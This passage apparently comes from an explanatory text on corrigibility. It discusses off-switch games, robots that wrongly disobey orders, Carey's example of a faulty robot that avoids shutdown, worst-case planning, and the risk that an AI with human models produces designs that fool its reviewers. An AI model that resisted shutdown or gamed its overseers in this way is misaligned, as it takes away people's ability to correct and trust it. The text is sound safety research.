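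Engineers could make the robot less confident than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more often. The researchers show that this makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two see different things. For instance, a robot may see that a courtyard is empty when the person can't. The paper finds that an AI always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one, but that simple attempts to encourage deference may backfire.

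*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns people's values is certain to shut down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know everything the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are demanding for a robot on a street. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes the more limited requirement that an agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. Designers could then exclude the toddler's requests, but they would have to specify in advance whose requests count.

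### When a robot wrongly sees no reason to defer

The proof about waiting assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't. In the paper's setup, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it or do what it thinks she really wants. If the person makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better than one that always obeys.

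The result can reverse if the robot doesn't know about something the user cares about. Suppose three routes take 100, 110 and 120 seconds, and the user orders the middle one because it is well lit. The robot knows only how long each route takes. If she likes fast trips, the first route is best, and if she likes slow ones, the last is. No strict preference about time makes the middle route best, so the robot treats her order as a mistake.

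In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the true model, and eventually did as well as possible. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. But extra features make missing goals harder to detect with Bobu and colleagues' method, because a robot with more features can explain almost anything a person does.

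Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. Their robot picks whichever goal makes the person's orders most probable. When it has seen only one order, such a robot will follow it if any possible goal makes that order the best choice. The test works as follows:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other orders.
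3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts using its own judgement.
4. Otherwise it assumes that its model lacks something and keeps obeying.

In the simulations, a robot that used this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that a robot can pass the test and still be dangerous. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. Suppose a programming error makes the robot record "stop" and "slow down" as the same action, which it always carries out by slowing down. When the user orders it to stop, the order it records matches the one it predicted. After ten orders, the robot concludes that its model is fine and keeps slowing down whenever she tells it to stop.

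Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever she tells it, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases this loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well she gives orders. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The robot values being off at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more, so nothing it could learn from her pressing the switch would make it choose to turn off.

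The person does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told. She can then order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

This works only as long as the faulty robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch operates. Programmers might reward it for being switched off, but a large reward would make even a working robot shut down for no reason. They could instead give it exactly the reward it expected from carrying on. Whether the robot avoids the switch would then depend on trivial details, such as whether doing so slightly raises or lowers its expected reward.

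Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code somebody can verify. The module must work even when the rest of the robot's model is badly wrong, and the robot must have no reason to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

The example shows that uncertainty alone is not enough to make a robot defer, but it can't show how often deference will fail, because the 10% error rate is invented. The faulty robot is uncertain about the value of the risky action, but every value it considers favours going ahead. The error can be subtler than a wrong sign. A slightly wrong discount factor can also lead a robot to infer a badly wrong goal.

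### Planning for the worst case

Instead of trusting one model, a robot can consider several models and choose the plan whose worst result across them is best. This can lead to a different choice from averaging, as the example of the busy pavement and the quiet street shows. The busy route was worth about 3.66 minus 24.2 times the chance of a collision, and the quiet one about 2.99 with no risk. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance is between 0.5% and 4%. At 4%, the busy route is worth about 2.69, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the quiet street. A robot that averages over the range, treating every value as equally likely, uses a chance of 2.25%. The busy route is then worth about 3.12, so that robot takes it.

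| Chance of a collision | Busy pavement | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.54 | 2.99 |
| 2.25% (the midpoint) | 3.12 | 2.99 |
| 4% | 2.69 | 2.99 |

A robot that considers every chance in this range equally likely takes the busy route. A robot that plans for the worst takes the quiet one, which guarantees 2.99. If the true chance is 1%, the cautious robot gets about 0.43 less on average than it would on the busy route.

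In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, extended this idea to tasks with many steps. In a robust Markov decision process, each action in each state has a set of possible transition probabilities, U(s, a), instead of a single list. The value of a state is

V(s) = max(a) min(P in U(s, a)) [r + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The agent chooses the action, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the probabilities that are worst for it. As long as the true probabilities are in the sets, the agent's expected total reward is at least V.

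This formula lets the adversary choose separately in every state, which makes planning much easier but can make the robot too pessimistic. Suppose the robot's route crosses two squares, only one of which has a market, and the market will delay it by ten minutes. The adversary can put a market in both squares, so the robot plans for a twenty-minute delay and may take a fifteen-minute detour to avoid a ten-minute delay. Limiting the adversary to one market makes the prediction more accurate, but in general such restrictions can make the best policy very hard to compute.

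Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on the same idea. It is designed to work without realizability, the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. It is a set of probability distributions (in the full theory, a slightly more general object). To evaluate a plan, the agent finds the worst expected result under each hypothesis, then averages these results, weighted by its confidence in each hypothesis.

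The robot described earlier keeps no record of the date, although people give way 80% of the time on weekends and 20% on school days. No fixed rate is correct for every day, but the hypothesis that the rate is always between 20% and 80% is true. The robot's hypotheses therefore no longer need to include a complete description of the street, only a true partial one.

Planning for the worst case makes the robot cautious. Suppose driving on gains 1 when somebody gives way and loses 1 when they don't. Its expected value is −0.6 in the worst case, so the robot always waits and gets 0, even on weekends, when driving on would have gained 0.6 on average. A more informative hypothesis, such as one that accounts for weekends, would let the robot do better, but somebody has to supply that hypothesis or give the robot a way to find it.

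Worst-case planners also have trouble learning. If they simply update every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule, they may later want to abandon a plan even though they have seen nothing unexpected. Kosoy and Appel's update rule avoids this by also keeping track of what the plan would have earned if the agent had observed something else. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as the best guarantee available in some repeated choices, though these are far simpler than a robot crossing a street.

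All worst-case methods depend on the set of possibilities they consider. If the set is too narrow, the truth may lie outside it and the guarantee fails. If it is wide enough to let every pedestrian go anywhere, the robot freezes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest applying worst-case methods to people's mistakes. In the courtyard example, suppose the user's error rate is between 10% and 50%. Waiting for her decision is then worth between 4.6 and −1, so a robot that plans for the worst would switch itself off without asking, although asking would usually help.

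Xu and colleagues would instead choose the agent's hypotheses so that no belief it could reach would justify an unsafe action. The robot that considered only two giving-way rates, 30% and 60%, made worse choices as it learned. If its engineers deleted the 60% hypothesis, it would always wait, which is the right choice. But the engineers would need to know which beliefs lead to harm, and the robot could not learn that driving on is safe in places where it is.

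### Leaving people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers might do better without a model of people, because such a model can do so much damage. They want more practical research on advanced AI that doesn't learn what people want or how they think, alongside the research that relies on human models.

Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and experts review the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows nothing about the experts, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it has a model of what they approve of, it may have found a bad design that they will like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A high mark is good evidence that a student knows the subject, unless she prepared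 only by studying past exams.

For example, suppose two AIs each produce a good design half the time, and experts approve every good design. Experts also approve 10% of the bad designs from the AI without a human model and 80% of those from the AI with one. An approved design is then good 91% of the time if it came from the AI without a human model, but only 56% of the time if it came from the other.

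Avoiding human models doesn't remove this problem completely. If the experts reject a design and the engineers adjust the AI until the experts are satisfied, the engineers may select an AI that happens to fool the experts. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system and not every time the AI searches for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A sign error that reverses the goal of an AI built to solve abstract puzzles will make it fail to solve them, but if the goal is a detailed description of what people value, the same error could make the AI seek what they most hate. An accurate model of people would also help a malfunctioning AI manipulate them, and someone could try to influence an AI that cared about people by threatening them. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might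 itself be able to suffer, and a system that models people might develop parts with their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this is only slightly more likely than in other systems.

The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that useful work for such an AI is hard to find. It could prove theorems or work out how to fit the most parcels into a van, but somebody still has to decide which parcels should go first, and that depends on what customers want. A delivery robot on a pavement at least needs to predict where people will walk, and even designing a transport system depends on how people travel.

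People can try to define a useful task precisely without referring to themselves, but they usually leave out something they care about. The engineers who rewarded their robot only for deliveries forgot about the vase. Designers have AI systems learn human preferences partly to avoid such omissions. Even a task that doesn't mention people can reveal something about them, as a set of puzzles reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. And an AI that models people may be better at many jobs, which would put developers who avoid such modeling at a disadvantage.

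These objections are strong for general-purpose assistants. Language models learn from human writing, so their makers can't easily keep knowledge of people out of them. The proposal is more practical for narrow tools. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research that could help with such tools, including ways to measure an AI's side effects and to keep it contained, but they note that some of it makes most sense for systems that deal with people. They also think designers should decide early whether to use human models, because if the models are worth using, it is important to make them very good.

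### What each method still assumes

No method works if everything in the robot might be wrong. The table lists the hard-coded off switch separately because it relies on different assumptions from a robot's own decision to defer.

| Method | What must still be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learn less when nothing fits | Behaviour the robot misunderstands looks improbable under every goal it considers | A wrong goal happens to fit |
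| Choose to defer to a person | The robot is uncertain about the right things, and the person usually decides well | Every value the robot considers favours going ahead |
| Obey a hard-coded off switch | The switch works, and the robot can't or won't avoid it | The robot finds a way round it, or nobody presses it in time |
| Plan for the worst case | The truth lies within the set of models | The set is too narrow, or so wide that the robot does nothing |
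| Leave people out | Somebody can describe the task fully without mentioning people | The description omits something people care about |

Engineers can combine several methods, but this adds little protection if they all rely on the same list of possible goals. Suppose the user steers the robot away from a playground because children are asleep in prams nearby, and the robot concludes that she dislikes the gravel there. That explanation fits her corrections well, so the robot detects no misfit. It doesn't ask her, because all the goals it still considers likely favour the smooth path between the prams. Planning for the worst case over those goals doesn't help, since none of them involves noise. A switch that cuts the power to the wheels doesn't depend on the list, so the user could still stop the robot if she noticed where it was going.
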